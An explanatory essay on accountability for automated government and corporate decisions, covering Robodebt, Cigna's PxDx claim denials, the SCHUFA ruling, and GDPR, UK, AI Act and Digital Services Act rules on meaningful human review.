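Meanwhile, a member of DHS's policy staff had concluded in October that a section of the Social Security Act permitted averaging, although existing policy did not. A checklist accompanying a draft proposal in December stated that the legal risk had been assessed and that no legislation was required. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted a DHS lawyer about the checklist. In January 2015, a DHS manager asked the department's lawyers three questions about the online process, including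 whether DHS could apply a result automatically when somebody failed to respond. He did not ask whether averaging was lawful, and the lawyers answered his questions without addressing it.

DSS's objection reached DHS anyway by mid-January, possibly in a telephone call, and from there it reached ministers. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, received a written brief that included DSS's advice that the scheme would need a change in the law. He signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should work on the necessary changes. By then, officials had found the defect and reported it to a minister, months before anyone received a letter.

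The warning was gone within two weeks, and by 3 March the proposal drafted for cabinet stated that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that DHS would not change how it assessed income. But the scheme still involved 866,857 reviews, and its expected savings had fallen only from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. The Royal Commission therefore did not think that anyone closely involved could have believed that averaging had been dropped. On 25 March, cabinet's spending committee approved the plan as one of 51 social services proposals in that year's budget.

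Ministers could approve and fund a policy, but only Parliament could change the legal method for measuring income. The change would have had to be retrospective, altering the terms on which people had received benefits years before. The Royal Commission thought it would certainly have met opposition in Parliament and among the public. Officials who wanted the savings quickly therefore had a reason not to ask for it.

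### Why later checks did not stop it

DHS rolled out the online system fully in September 2016. By January 2017, news outlets were running many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of the debts from a debt collector. Outlets also reported a young man's suicide. The government's critics were already pointing out that averaging produced false debts, and several institutions had the power to examine whether averaging was legal.

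The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017. DSS obtained new in-house advice that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, though the advice cited no statute or court decision. DSS sent the Ombudsman this advice and released the 2014 advice only when pressed. Officials explained the contradiction by telling him that DHS had since changed the process to let people correct the figures, but the plan had included this from the start. In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited his report when anyone questioned the scheme's legality, so the failed inquiry made Robodebt harder to challenge.

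People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove what a person had earned. That reasoning applied to every averaged debt, but the tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions. DHS corrected the individual cases and otherwise ignored the rulings. Under the departments' own arrangements, it should have asked DSS to consider an appeal, which might have settled the point for everyone.

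In mid-2018, DHS finally referred one such ruling to DSS, which asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August, DSS received the firm's draft, which stated that the law did not permit this kind of averaging. DSS never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

Two court cases ended the scheme. In the first, brought by a recipient called Masterton, DHS recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. The government also asked the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, for an opinion. He advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without other evidence that the person had earned a steady income. On 19 November, five years and twelve days after DSS's first written warning, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on that data alone. It then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the Federal Court declared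 that such data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

### Forty-three years of reviews in forty-three weeks

Before Robodebt, a mismatch in the data only started an investigation. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide detailed pay information. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. In November 2014 a DHS manager told a colleague that a single year's data had produced mismatches for 260,000 people, and that the department had the resources to review about 30,000.

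After the September 2016 launch, DHS sent 20,000 letters a week. The original 866,857 reviews would have taken about 43 years at the old rate and about 43 weeks at the new one. This comparison exaggerates the gain, because a letter is not a completed review, and the online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries. Still, DHS had removed the slow part of the process, which was the officer's work between finding a mismatch and raising a debt.

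A DSS official had identified the fault in 2014, before the system existed, so the time to detect it in the exposure formula was negative. As at Knight, nearly all the exposure came from the time taken to stop the system, but DSS already knew the cause, while Knight's staff were still looking for it.

The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion, according to the Royal Commission. Other counts of the people affected are higher because they include people who never paid. *Robodebt*, an account by the Australian Greens political party, puts the number of people with debts against them at 453,000. It also says the Royal Commission estimated that the scheme, which the government had introduced to save money, cost it a net $565 million.

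The recipients' class action led to several settlements, and the reported totals vary with what they include. The New Daily (2023) reports $1.2 billion for the agreement reached in 2020, while SBS reports $1.8 billion for the settlement the Federal Court approved in 2021. Both totals include refunds and cancelled debts as well as compensation. In September 2025, after claimants had used evidence from the Royal Commission to challenge the first settlement, the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation. SBS also reports that the scheme has been linked to multiple suicides.

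### Checking the arithmetic

Suppose DHS had kept a perfect log of the honest claimant's case. It would show $26,000 from the tax office, 26 fortnights, an average of $1,000 and a debt of $5,850, along with the time of each step and the software version. Every entry would be correct. An auditor who repeated the calculation would also get $5,850, and could check every debt in the system this way without finding the fault.

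Putting a person in charge of each calculation would not have helped either. DHS came close to testing this in 2015, when it ran a manual version of the scheme. Staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when someone failed to reply, so they were applying the same unlawful rule more slowly. The old reviews had been safer because officers collected different evidence, such as an employer's record of what it had paid and when. Bringing back that work would have meant abandoning Robodebt's method and most of its speed.

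A full decision record might have exposed the problem sooner. If DHS had been obliged to name, on every debt notice, the legal provision that allowed it to treat average income as actual income, someone would have had to look for that provision. The actual notices did not explain how DHS had calculated the debt, which made it very hard to prepare an appeal. But a better record would only have shown the same problem that DSS's advice had already identified in 2014. All the debts depended on the single decision to use averaging, so they were all invalid for the same reason.

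Three of the Royal Commission's recommendations therefore concern proposals before launch. Every new proposal to cabinet should state whether it needs a change in the law to operate lawfully, as distinct from a change to authorise the spending. Any legal advice on that question should accompany the proposal. The proposal should also state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal service, has reviewed the advice and agrees with it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process.

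Validating authority this way takes little legal work, since lawyers have to examine one grant instead of hundreds of thousands of debts. But it depends on an honest description of the scheme. The 2015 cabinet proposal did not mention averaging, so a lawyer who read only that document would have had nothing to object to. Attaching the earlier advice is the more useful safeguard, because anyone who read both documents could then see the contradiction between them.

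### Whose decision it is when a computer decides

Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the secretary of the responsible department, its most senior official, to arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The law then treats each of those decisions as the secretary's own, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains. A department therefore can't disown a decision by blaming its software, as Air Canada appeared to do with its chatbot.

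However, attributing a computer's decisions to the secretary does not expand the secretary's powers, so a secretary who has no power to base a debt on averaged income does not gain it by having a computer do the averaging. Section 6A also makes one person the formal decision-maker in thousands of cases that he or she has never seen, while the people who write the system's rules determine the outcomes.

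The position is less clear when the law gives an official discretion. According to guidance that the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes, the courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion personally, and agencies should get independent legal advice before automating one. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, gives firmer guidance for new laws. Its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells departments that a system needs express authority to make administrative decisions under legislation.

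### Cancelled payments after the law changed

A more recent Australian failure involved authority that had once been valid. The Targeted Compliance Framework, in use since 2018, penalises unemployed people who repeatedly fail to attend appointments, apply for jobs or meet similar conditions. An official at Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS, decided whether someone at the last stage had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded none, the computer immediately cancelled the payment. Until April 2022 the law required this, because it stated that the secretary "must" apply the penalty.

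Parliament then changed "must" to "may". After that, an official who rejected someone's excuse also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in the circumstances. The explanatory material gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. Nobody changed the system or the instructions to staff, and payments continued to stop as soon as an official recorded the failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the unchanged system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people by July 2024, when the secretary of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paused the cancellations. Another 45 people lost payments automatically after the pause, under a different section of the Act, and the department did not pause those cancellations until September.

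A person took part in each of the 964 decisions but considered only the first of the two questions that the amended law required. Speed contributed little to that total, because the system cancelled little more than one payment a day. The error lasted 27 months because the department's policy team assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant. The department told the Ombudsman that it had planned no changes because the amendment was supposed to reflect existing practice.

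Someone whose payment was cancelled had to wait four weeks and then reapply. At 2025 rates, a person on the full payment would lose at least $1,430 in that time, from an income already below the poverty line.

The same 2022 law required the secretary to create a Digital Protections Framework covering fairness, transparency and human rights in online employment services. More than three years later, the framework still did not exist. The department had delayed it after the Robodebt report to keep it consistent with wider reforms, but the Ombudsman did not accept this as a reason to leave people unprotected in the meantime. In June 2025, the consultancy Deloitte completed a review of the computer system and could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

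The department has committed not to resume automated cancellations until its systems comply with the law, according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*. A second investigation, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), examined how the agencies were compensating people and supervising the private employment providers that make some of the decisions. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted the recommendations that applied to it in the *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

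### Reform by the end of 2026

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Departments would tell people in plain language when a computer makes decisions, give them a clear way to seek review, and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. A new or existing body could audit the systems. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the Commission's numbered recommendations, fully or in principle.

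Progress on a framework to regulate automated decision-making in federal agencies has been slow. The government consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In April 2026, independent MP Kate Chaney complained in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) that nothing had changed while the government was introducing new automated tools in aged care and disability services. Three months later, the government still intended to develop the framework but had not yet done so (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026).

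The aged care tool, which classifies the needs of older people who apply for support, has already caused a dispute over authority. In the months after the tool was introduced, the department received 834 requests for internal review of its results. The Senate passed a bill to ensure that professional assessors can override the tool, but the lower house had not passed it as of July 2026, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

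From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they automate and the personal information they use, as Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* explains. Under a similar rule in 2016, Robodebt's recipients could have learned that a computer was assessing them, but not that it had no legal basis for doing so.

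### Who answered for Robodebt

The government answered to the Federal Court in 2019 and paid through the class action. Holding individual officials to account took much longer. The Royal Commission began in August 2022, after a change of government, and questioned ministers and officials in public. It had no power to punish anyone, so in July 2023 it referred people to other bodies in a sealed chapter of its report. The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the civil service, found in 2024 that twelve current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct.

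Six of the referrals went to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 not to investigate. After complaints, its inspector found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A former High Court judge reconsidered the decision, and an investigation began in April 2025. The commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced the outcome on 11 March 2026, nearly eleven years after the cabinet committee approved the scheme.

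The commission found serious corrupt conduct by two people. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, intentionally misled DSS officials while they were preparing the 2015 cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including Morrison and the former head of DHS, Kathryn Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Both findings of corrupt conduct were for misleading other officials, not for the decision to raise debts without legal authority, which was outside the commission's task.

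The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. Key admissions and statements from its investigation are not admissible in a criminal court, and it considered the remaining evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

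## Cigna, SCHUFA and the question of who made the decision

The Robodebt debts were invalid because nobody had legal authority to raise them. Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, did have authority to refuse patients' claims, and a doctor signed each refusal. The dispute is over whether the doctors made those decisions or software had made them before the doctors signed.

### How PxDx worked

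In March 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, which drew on internal Cigna documents and interviews with former staff. It described a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". When American doctors bill an insurer, they send one code for the test or treatment and another for the patient's condition. For certain procedures, Cigna kept a list of the conditions that justified payment. Cigna paid the claims that matched the list, and the software sent the rest to a medical director, a doctor employed by the company, who could sign a batch of refusals at once. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign fifty.

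Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and his physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test in autumn 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous vitamin D deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. He then appealed to an independent reviewer, who found seven months after the test that it had been justified, and Cigna paid. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* argues that this case is a poor example, but expresses little doubt that Cigna, like every other insurer, refuses claims it should pay.

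Before PxDx, Cigna paid many claims of this size without looking at them. A refusal on medical grounds normally went through a nurse and then a medical director, which could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying for the test was cheaper. That expense protected patients from refusals, including some that would have been correct. Alan Muney, the executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that the system let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny.

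Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating, in a 2014 internal presentation, that PxDx would refuse more than 17,800 claims for it a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Until then, it had been paying for every such test. If an ordinary review cost even $200, reviewing those claims individually would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the saving.

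A former official who helped conceive the programme said he and his colleagues thought it might fall into a legal grey zone. Unlike Robodebt's managers, who avoided this sort of question, they asked Cigna's lawyers, who approved the programme. The courts are now examining whether it was legal.

### A hundred hours for 300,000 refusals

According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, or two and a half 40-hour weeks for one doctor.

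The refusals were also concentrated among a few doctors. In January and February 2022, one doctor refused 121,000 claims, and two colleagues refused more than 80,000 and more than 63,000, for a total of at least 264,000. At the average speed, the first doctor's refusals would have taken about 40 hours, or an hour each working day for nearly 3,000 claims. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared.

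If a doctor needed five minutes to check each claim properly, the same refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, and Cigna would have needed roughly 75 doctors working on them full time. The five minutes is an invented figure, and a low one for any claim that involves reading a medical file. Muney said that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors and would add to the cost of medicine.

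The doctors needed more information, as well as more time, to exercise judgement. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims sent to them for refusal lacked basic information such as the patient's race and gender. A doctor who spent an hour on such a claim could confirm that the two codes didn't match, but not find out whether the patient needed the test.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the doctors had formal authority over each claim, but whoever wrote the list had most of the real authority. Removing one diagnosis from the list would cause thousands of future claims to be refused. The letter to the patient named the medical director who had signed it but did not identify the people who had chosen the rule.

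Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx refusal. At that rate, 15,000 of the 300,000 refusals would have received a second look. ProPublica reported in May 2023 that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, had written to Cigna about appeals in its Medicare Advantage plans. According to her letter, members appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. The 80% figure can't be applied to PxDx, because these were a different kind of decision and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But a low appeal rate is weak evidence of accuracy when the bill is a few hundred dollars and an appeal can take months.

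### Cigna's account

Cigna disputes much of this. Its reply, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, describes PxDx as a tool for paying doctors faster. The company uses it for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening, which Cigna covers only for specific diagnoses. The software approves 94% of the claims it checks, and the refusals make up less than 1% of all the claims Cigna receives.

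Cigna argues that the review denies nobody care because it happens after treatment. The company says most patients also pay nothing extra, because doctors in its network should not bill them for the unpaid service. A doctor who entered the wrong code can correct it and resubmit the claim. Cigna also says that the savings go to its clients, such as employers that sponsor health plans, and that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims.

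Cigna's 94% figure and ProPublica's count of 300,000 refusals can both be true. If 6% of the checked claims failed and those failures were the 300,000 refusals, PxDx checked about 5 million claims in the two months. A system can speed up payment for most people and still refuse many claims without individual review.

Cigna and ProPublica disagree more sharply about Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Cigna says it modelled PxDx largely on Medicare's process, which rejects a claim with an unsuitable diagnosis code and gives the physician no chance to discuss it with another doctor. ProPublica reports that Medicare's system blocks wrongly coded claims but does not reject payment on medical grounds. A physician who receives a coding rejection has to correct the form, but a finding of "not medically necessary" is a judgement about a patient.

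Three days after patients sued it, Cigna (2023) said in a press statement that PxDx was software and "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether services were medically necessary. In computing, a procedure that compares two codes with a list is an algorithm, though a very simple one.

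Cigna's best argument, which does not depend on that word, appears in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side summarised its case for the court. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. It says they could do this efficiently because it had already drawn up its policies from the scientific literature. On this view, experts exercised judgement when they wrote the policy, and applying it to a claim for a chemical peel takes very little judgement. Many organisations work this way, and it may be sensible for some procedures on the list. But Cigna had told its customers that a doctor would make the decision, and California law required a doctor to make it.

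### The lawsuit

Patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in a federal court in California on 24 July 2023. They are suing under ERISA, the federal law on employer benefit plans, and California's law against unfair business practices. Cigna asked the judge, Dale Drozd, to dismiss the case.

His ruling, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), allowed part of the case to continue. The patients' plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors operated PxDx. Drozd found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plans' plain language. He also found that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly could not even oversee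 the algorithm.

At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The ruling therefore establishes, for this case, that if Cigna's doctors worked as alleged, their signatures were not enough, but it leaves open whether they did work that way.

Cigna won several points. Drozd dismissed the claim that it had wrongly withheld benefits, because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The complaint about who had made the decision survived, and the patients can win on it without proving that Cigna should have paid for any of the tests. The main remedy would be an order to change how Cigna handles insurance claims.

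Three of the six patients also had no grounds to complain about PxDx. Cigna sends a separate letter for each PxDx refusal, and it had no such letters on file for them. The patients said that Cigna often hid its use of PxDx but offered no evidence. Cigna's record of how it had handled each claim protected it in this case, so such records can benefit firms that see them only as a cost.

By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides asked the court to extend the patients' deadline for requesting a class action to 29 October. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027, nearly six years after the two months covered by ProPublica's documents. The parties are sharing witnesses and evidence with a second proposed PxDx class action in Connecticut.

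### What California now requires of the reviewer

When ProPublica's story came out, section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, to refuse a request because the care was not medically necessary. Cigna argues that its doctors satisfied this rule. The statute leaves room for that argument because it specifies who must decide but not what deciding involves.

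California responded with Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 1 January 2025. It applies to health plans and insurers that use "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to review care, so a company can't avoid the law by proving that its software is too simple to count as an algorithm. According to the California Legislature's text, the bill amends a section that already covered reviews before, during and after treatment. Cigna's point that PxDx operates only after treatment would therefore not exempt the company.

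Under the new rules, software may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The licensed professional must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's relevant medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. A company that shows its doctors only two codes and a button would breach this requirement, no matter how long they spent on each case. The statute also requires the software to take account of individual clinical information and allows state regulators to inspect the software.

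Clearpol's *SB 1120*, a vendor's guide for nursing homes, summarizes the rule as allowing an algorithm to recommend a refusal but not to make one. Software can still approve claims alone. An insurer that wants to refuse a claim must pay a professional to review it, which restores part of the cost that PxDx removed.

The Act sets no minimum review time and no limit on how many cases a doctor may handle in a day. Drozd held that federal law did not displace California's older rule on who may refuse care, because that rule regulates insurance. But the Act still leaves out many patients, because ERISA generally prevents states from applying insurance rules to plans that employers fund themselves. Many large employers fund their own plans and have a company such as Cigna administer them.

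### The SCHUFA score

Nine months after ProPublica's story, the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar problem, except that one company ran the software and another signed off on the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, calculates a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan, and sells the score to lenders.

After receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in the court papers as OQ. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers decided whom to lend to. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She took the authority to the administrative court in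 Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice for its view.

The case, C-634/21, concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

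SCHUFA's argument would have left OQ unable to get an explanation of the main reason for her refusal. If the score was only preparation for a decision, SCHUFA had made no decision and owed her neither the protections in Article 22 nor the explanation that comes with them. The lender had made a decision, but it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so it couldn't explain it. In Bovens's terms, the actor who could explain had no duty to do so. The Court saw a risk that companies could circumvent Article 22 in this way, leaving a gap in legal protection.

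On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union closed the gap by treating the calculation of the score as itself a decision. The ruling applies when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

The Court set no percentage for "strongly", and its test makes SCHUFA's legal duties depend on how its customers use its scores. The same score could be a decision if a bank simply follows it, but only information if the bank also considers the applicant's income and savings. SCHUFA cannot easily tell which banks do this, and every bank has a reason to say that it does.

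### PxDx under the SCHUFA test

Although European law did not govern Cigna's treatment of American patients, the Court's test is useful for analysing PxDx because it depends on what determined the result, not just on who signed the final decision.

| Question | SCHUFA | PxDx |
|---|---|---|
| What did the software produce? | A score for one person | A match or mismatch for one claim |
| Who acted on it? | A lender, a separate company | A medical director at the same company |
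| How closely did the action follow? | In almost all cases, the Wiesbaden court found | Almost always, by former doctors' accounts; Cigna disputes this |
| What was the effect? | No loan | No payment, and sometimes a bill for the patient |

If the former doctors are right, those who signed the refusals drew very strongly on the mismatch, because they had hardly anything else to draw on. The mismatch would then be the decision, and the signature would only communicate it. Cigna would reply that its doctors had the policy in front of them and could decline to approve a refusal. The most useful missing number is how often they declined. Cigna's account would be far more convincing if doctors sent back 15% of the mismatches than if they sent back one in ten thousand.

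Cigna could also argue that the effect was not significant enough, because many patients never received a bill. A refusal to pay what an insurance contract promises is probably a legal effect even when the sum is small. But the patients would still have to show that the contract promised the payment, which they failed to do in California.

Cigna both wrote the list and signed the refusals, so there was no gap between companies of the kind that worried the Court. A European court might not need the SCHUFA reasoning and could just ask whether the doctor's involvement was real. Because diagnosis codes are health data, Article 22's stricter conditions for such data would also apply, and a contract alone would not justify an automated refusal.

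### What counts as human involvement

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data, and do more than make a token gesture.

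The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a test of this kind to Uber in April 2023. Drivers complained that the company had deactivated their accounts automatically after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber replied that employees had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic, because Uber had not given enough evidence of what they did or how qualified they were. An organisation that relies on a human reviewer therefore needs evidence of the review.

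In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would clarify when automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a company count an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree before the change becomes law.

Britain has already replaced its version of Article 22 with four new articles, under provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful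 human involvement.

The British law also allows more automation than before. An organisation may make most significant decisions by software alone if it informs the person and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. An honest organisation may find this attractive, because it can admit that software refused an application and spend its reviewers' time on the people who object. The disadvantage is that people who don't object get no human review, and by Cigna's own estimate they were 95% of its patients.

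The EU's AI Act starts earlier, with the system's design. Article 14 requires the maker of a "high-risk" AI system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

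These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Other parts of the Act, which entered into force in August 2024, already apply. Its bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025.

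Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 should apply to AI systems that do what SCHUFA's score does. It would probably not apply to PxDx. The list includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but does not mention a private insurer's refusal of claims. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The income averaging at the centre of Robodebt would probably be excluded for the same reason.

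| Rule | What brings a system under it | What the human must have or do | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Any software tool used to review medical necessity | Be licensed and competent, consider the individual patient, make any refusal | January 2025 |
| GDPR Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | Authority and competence to change the decision, and the relevant data | May 2018 |
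| UK articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Be available to intervene if the person asks | February 2026 |
| AI Act Article 14 | An AI system on the high-risk list | Understanding, and the ability to override and stop | Due December 2027 |

### Paying for a signature

Critics object that such rules produce signatures without judgement. Cigna is their best evidence, because the law already required a doctor and every PxDx refusal had a doctor's name on it. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the promise of human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. Stanford Law School's essay on the accountability lag similarly describes organisations that preserve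 the appearance of responsibility by keeping a reviewer in place after the workload has made review impossible.

A nominal reviewer can also make accountability worse by absorbing the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they take the impact of a failure, as the front of a car does, and protect the system. ProPublica named the three medical directors with the highest totals, while most of the people who decided which diagnoses to put on the list stayed anonymous.

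The objection is right about rules that require only that a person be present. But a rule can also require specific conditions for judgement, and an outsider can check several of them.

Time is the easiest to check, since Cigna already counted its doctors' cases every month. A regulator with those scorecards could have checked it with simple arithmetic. Information takes a little more work to check because an inspector has to look at what a reviewer's screen shows. SB 1120 helps by specifying what the reviewer must consider.

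The power to refuse is harder to verify, because a reviewer may have it on paper but be punished for using it. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports the case of Debby Day, a medical director who said the company warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. She was finding mistakes in files that nurses had prepared, including the wrong patient, body part or disease. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient when her newborn needed the epilepsy evaluation, and Day's correction avoided an almost certain refusal. This work was separate from PxDx, but it shows that records of review time, which could expose rubber-stamping, can also help an employer pressure reviewers into it. An inspector should therefore look at how managers treat the slowest reviewers.

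None of these checks proves that anyone exercised judgement. A reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on a case cannot have done so, but one who spends five minutes may only have been waiting for the software to enable the button. Van Terheyden's first appeal presumably took longer than 1.2 seconds to review, and the doctor who looked at his records still reached a conclusion that made little sense.

A more direct test is to plant errors. An insurer or regulator could put 100 plainly wrong refusals into a batch of 10,000 and count how many the reviewer sends back. Someone who signs fifty in ten seconds would miss nearly all of them. Reviewers may learn to spot the planted cases, and a reviewer who catches obvious mistakes may still miss subtle ones. But the test measures what the reviewer contributes. A signature alone doesn't, and neither does an overrule rate, because a low rate can mean either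 that the reviewer isn't checking the cases or that the software is usually right.

Another option is to review far fewer cases much more thoroughly. Suppose a doctor outside Cigna's claims department had taken 1,000 of the 300,000 refusals at random and spent twenty minutes on each, with the full medical file. This would have taken about 333 hours, compared with 25,000 hours for a five-minute look at every claim. If 10% of the sample were wrong, the true rate would probably lie between 8% and 12%, or about 30,000 wrong refusals in two months. The review would not help patients whose refusals fell outside the sample, but it could identify the entries on the list that cause the most mistakes. Correcting one entry would change thousands of later decisions, including those for patients who would never have appealed.

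## The European database of content moderation decisions

The public learned how Cigna refused claims because internal documents reached reporters. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), by contrast, requires disclosure. An online platform that removes a post or suspends an account must explain the decision to the user and send a copy of the explanation, without personal data, to a database that anyone can search.

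### What platforms have to file

Article 17 of the DSA calls the explanation a *statement of reasons*. It must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, the rule the platform applied and why the content broke it. It must also disclose any use of automated means and tell the user how to seek redress. Article 24(5) requires online platforms, such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores, to file their statements "without undue delay". The European Commission has published them since 25 September 2023.

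The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out the format. Its main fields are:

| Field | What the platform enters |
|---|---|
| Restriction | For example, removal, reduced visibility, suspended payments or a closed account |
| Ground | Illegal content, or content that breaks the platform's terms |
| Explanation | Why the content falls under that ground, in up to 2,000 characters |
| Facts | The facts and circumstances relied on, in up to 5,000 characters |
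| Source | The platform's own initiative, or a notice from someone else |
| Automated detection | Yes or no |
| Automated decision | Fully, partially or not automated |
| Dates and territory | When the content appeared, when the restriction starts and ends, and where it applies |

In early September 2026, the European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms over the previous 180 days. The platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) reports that the six-month count had reached 4.7 billion by 16 November. That is about 26 million statements a day, or 300 a second.

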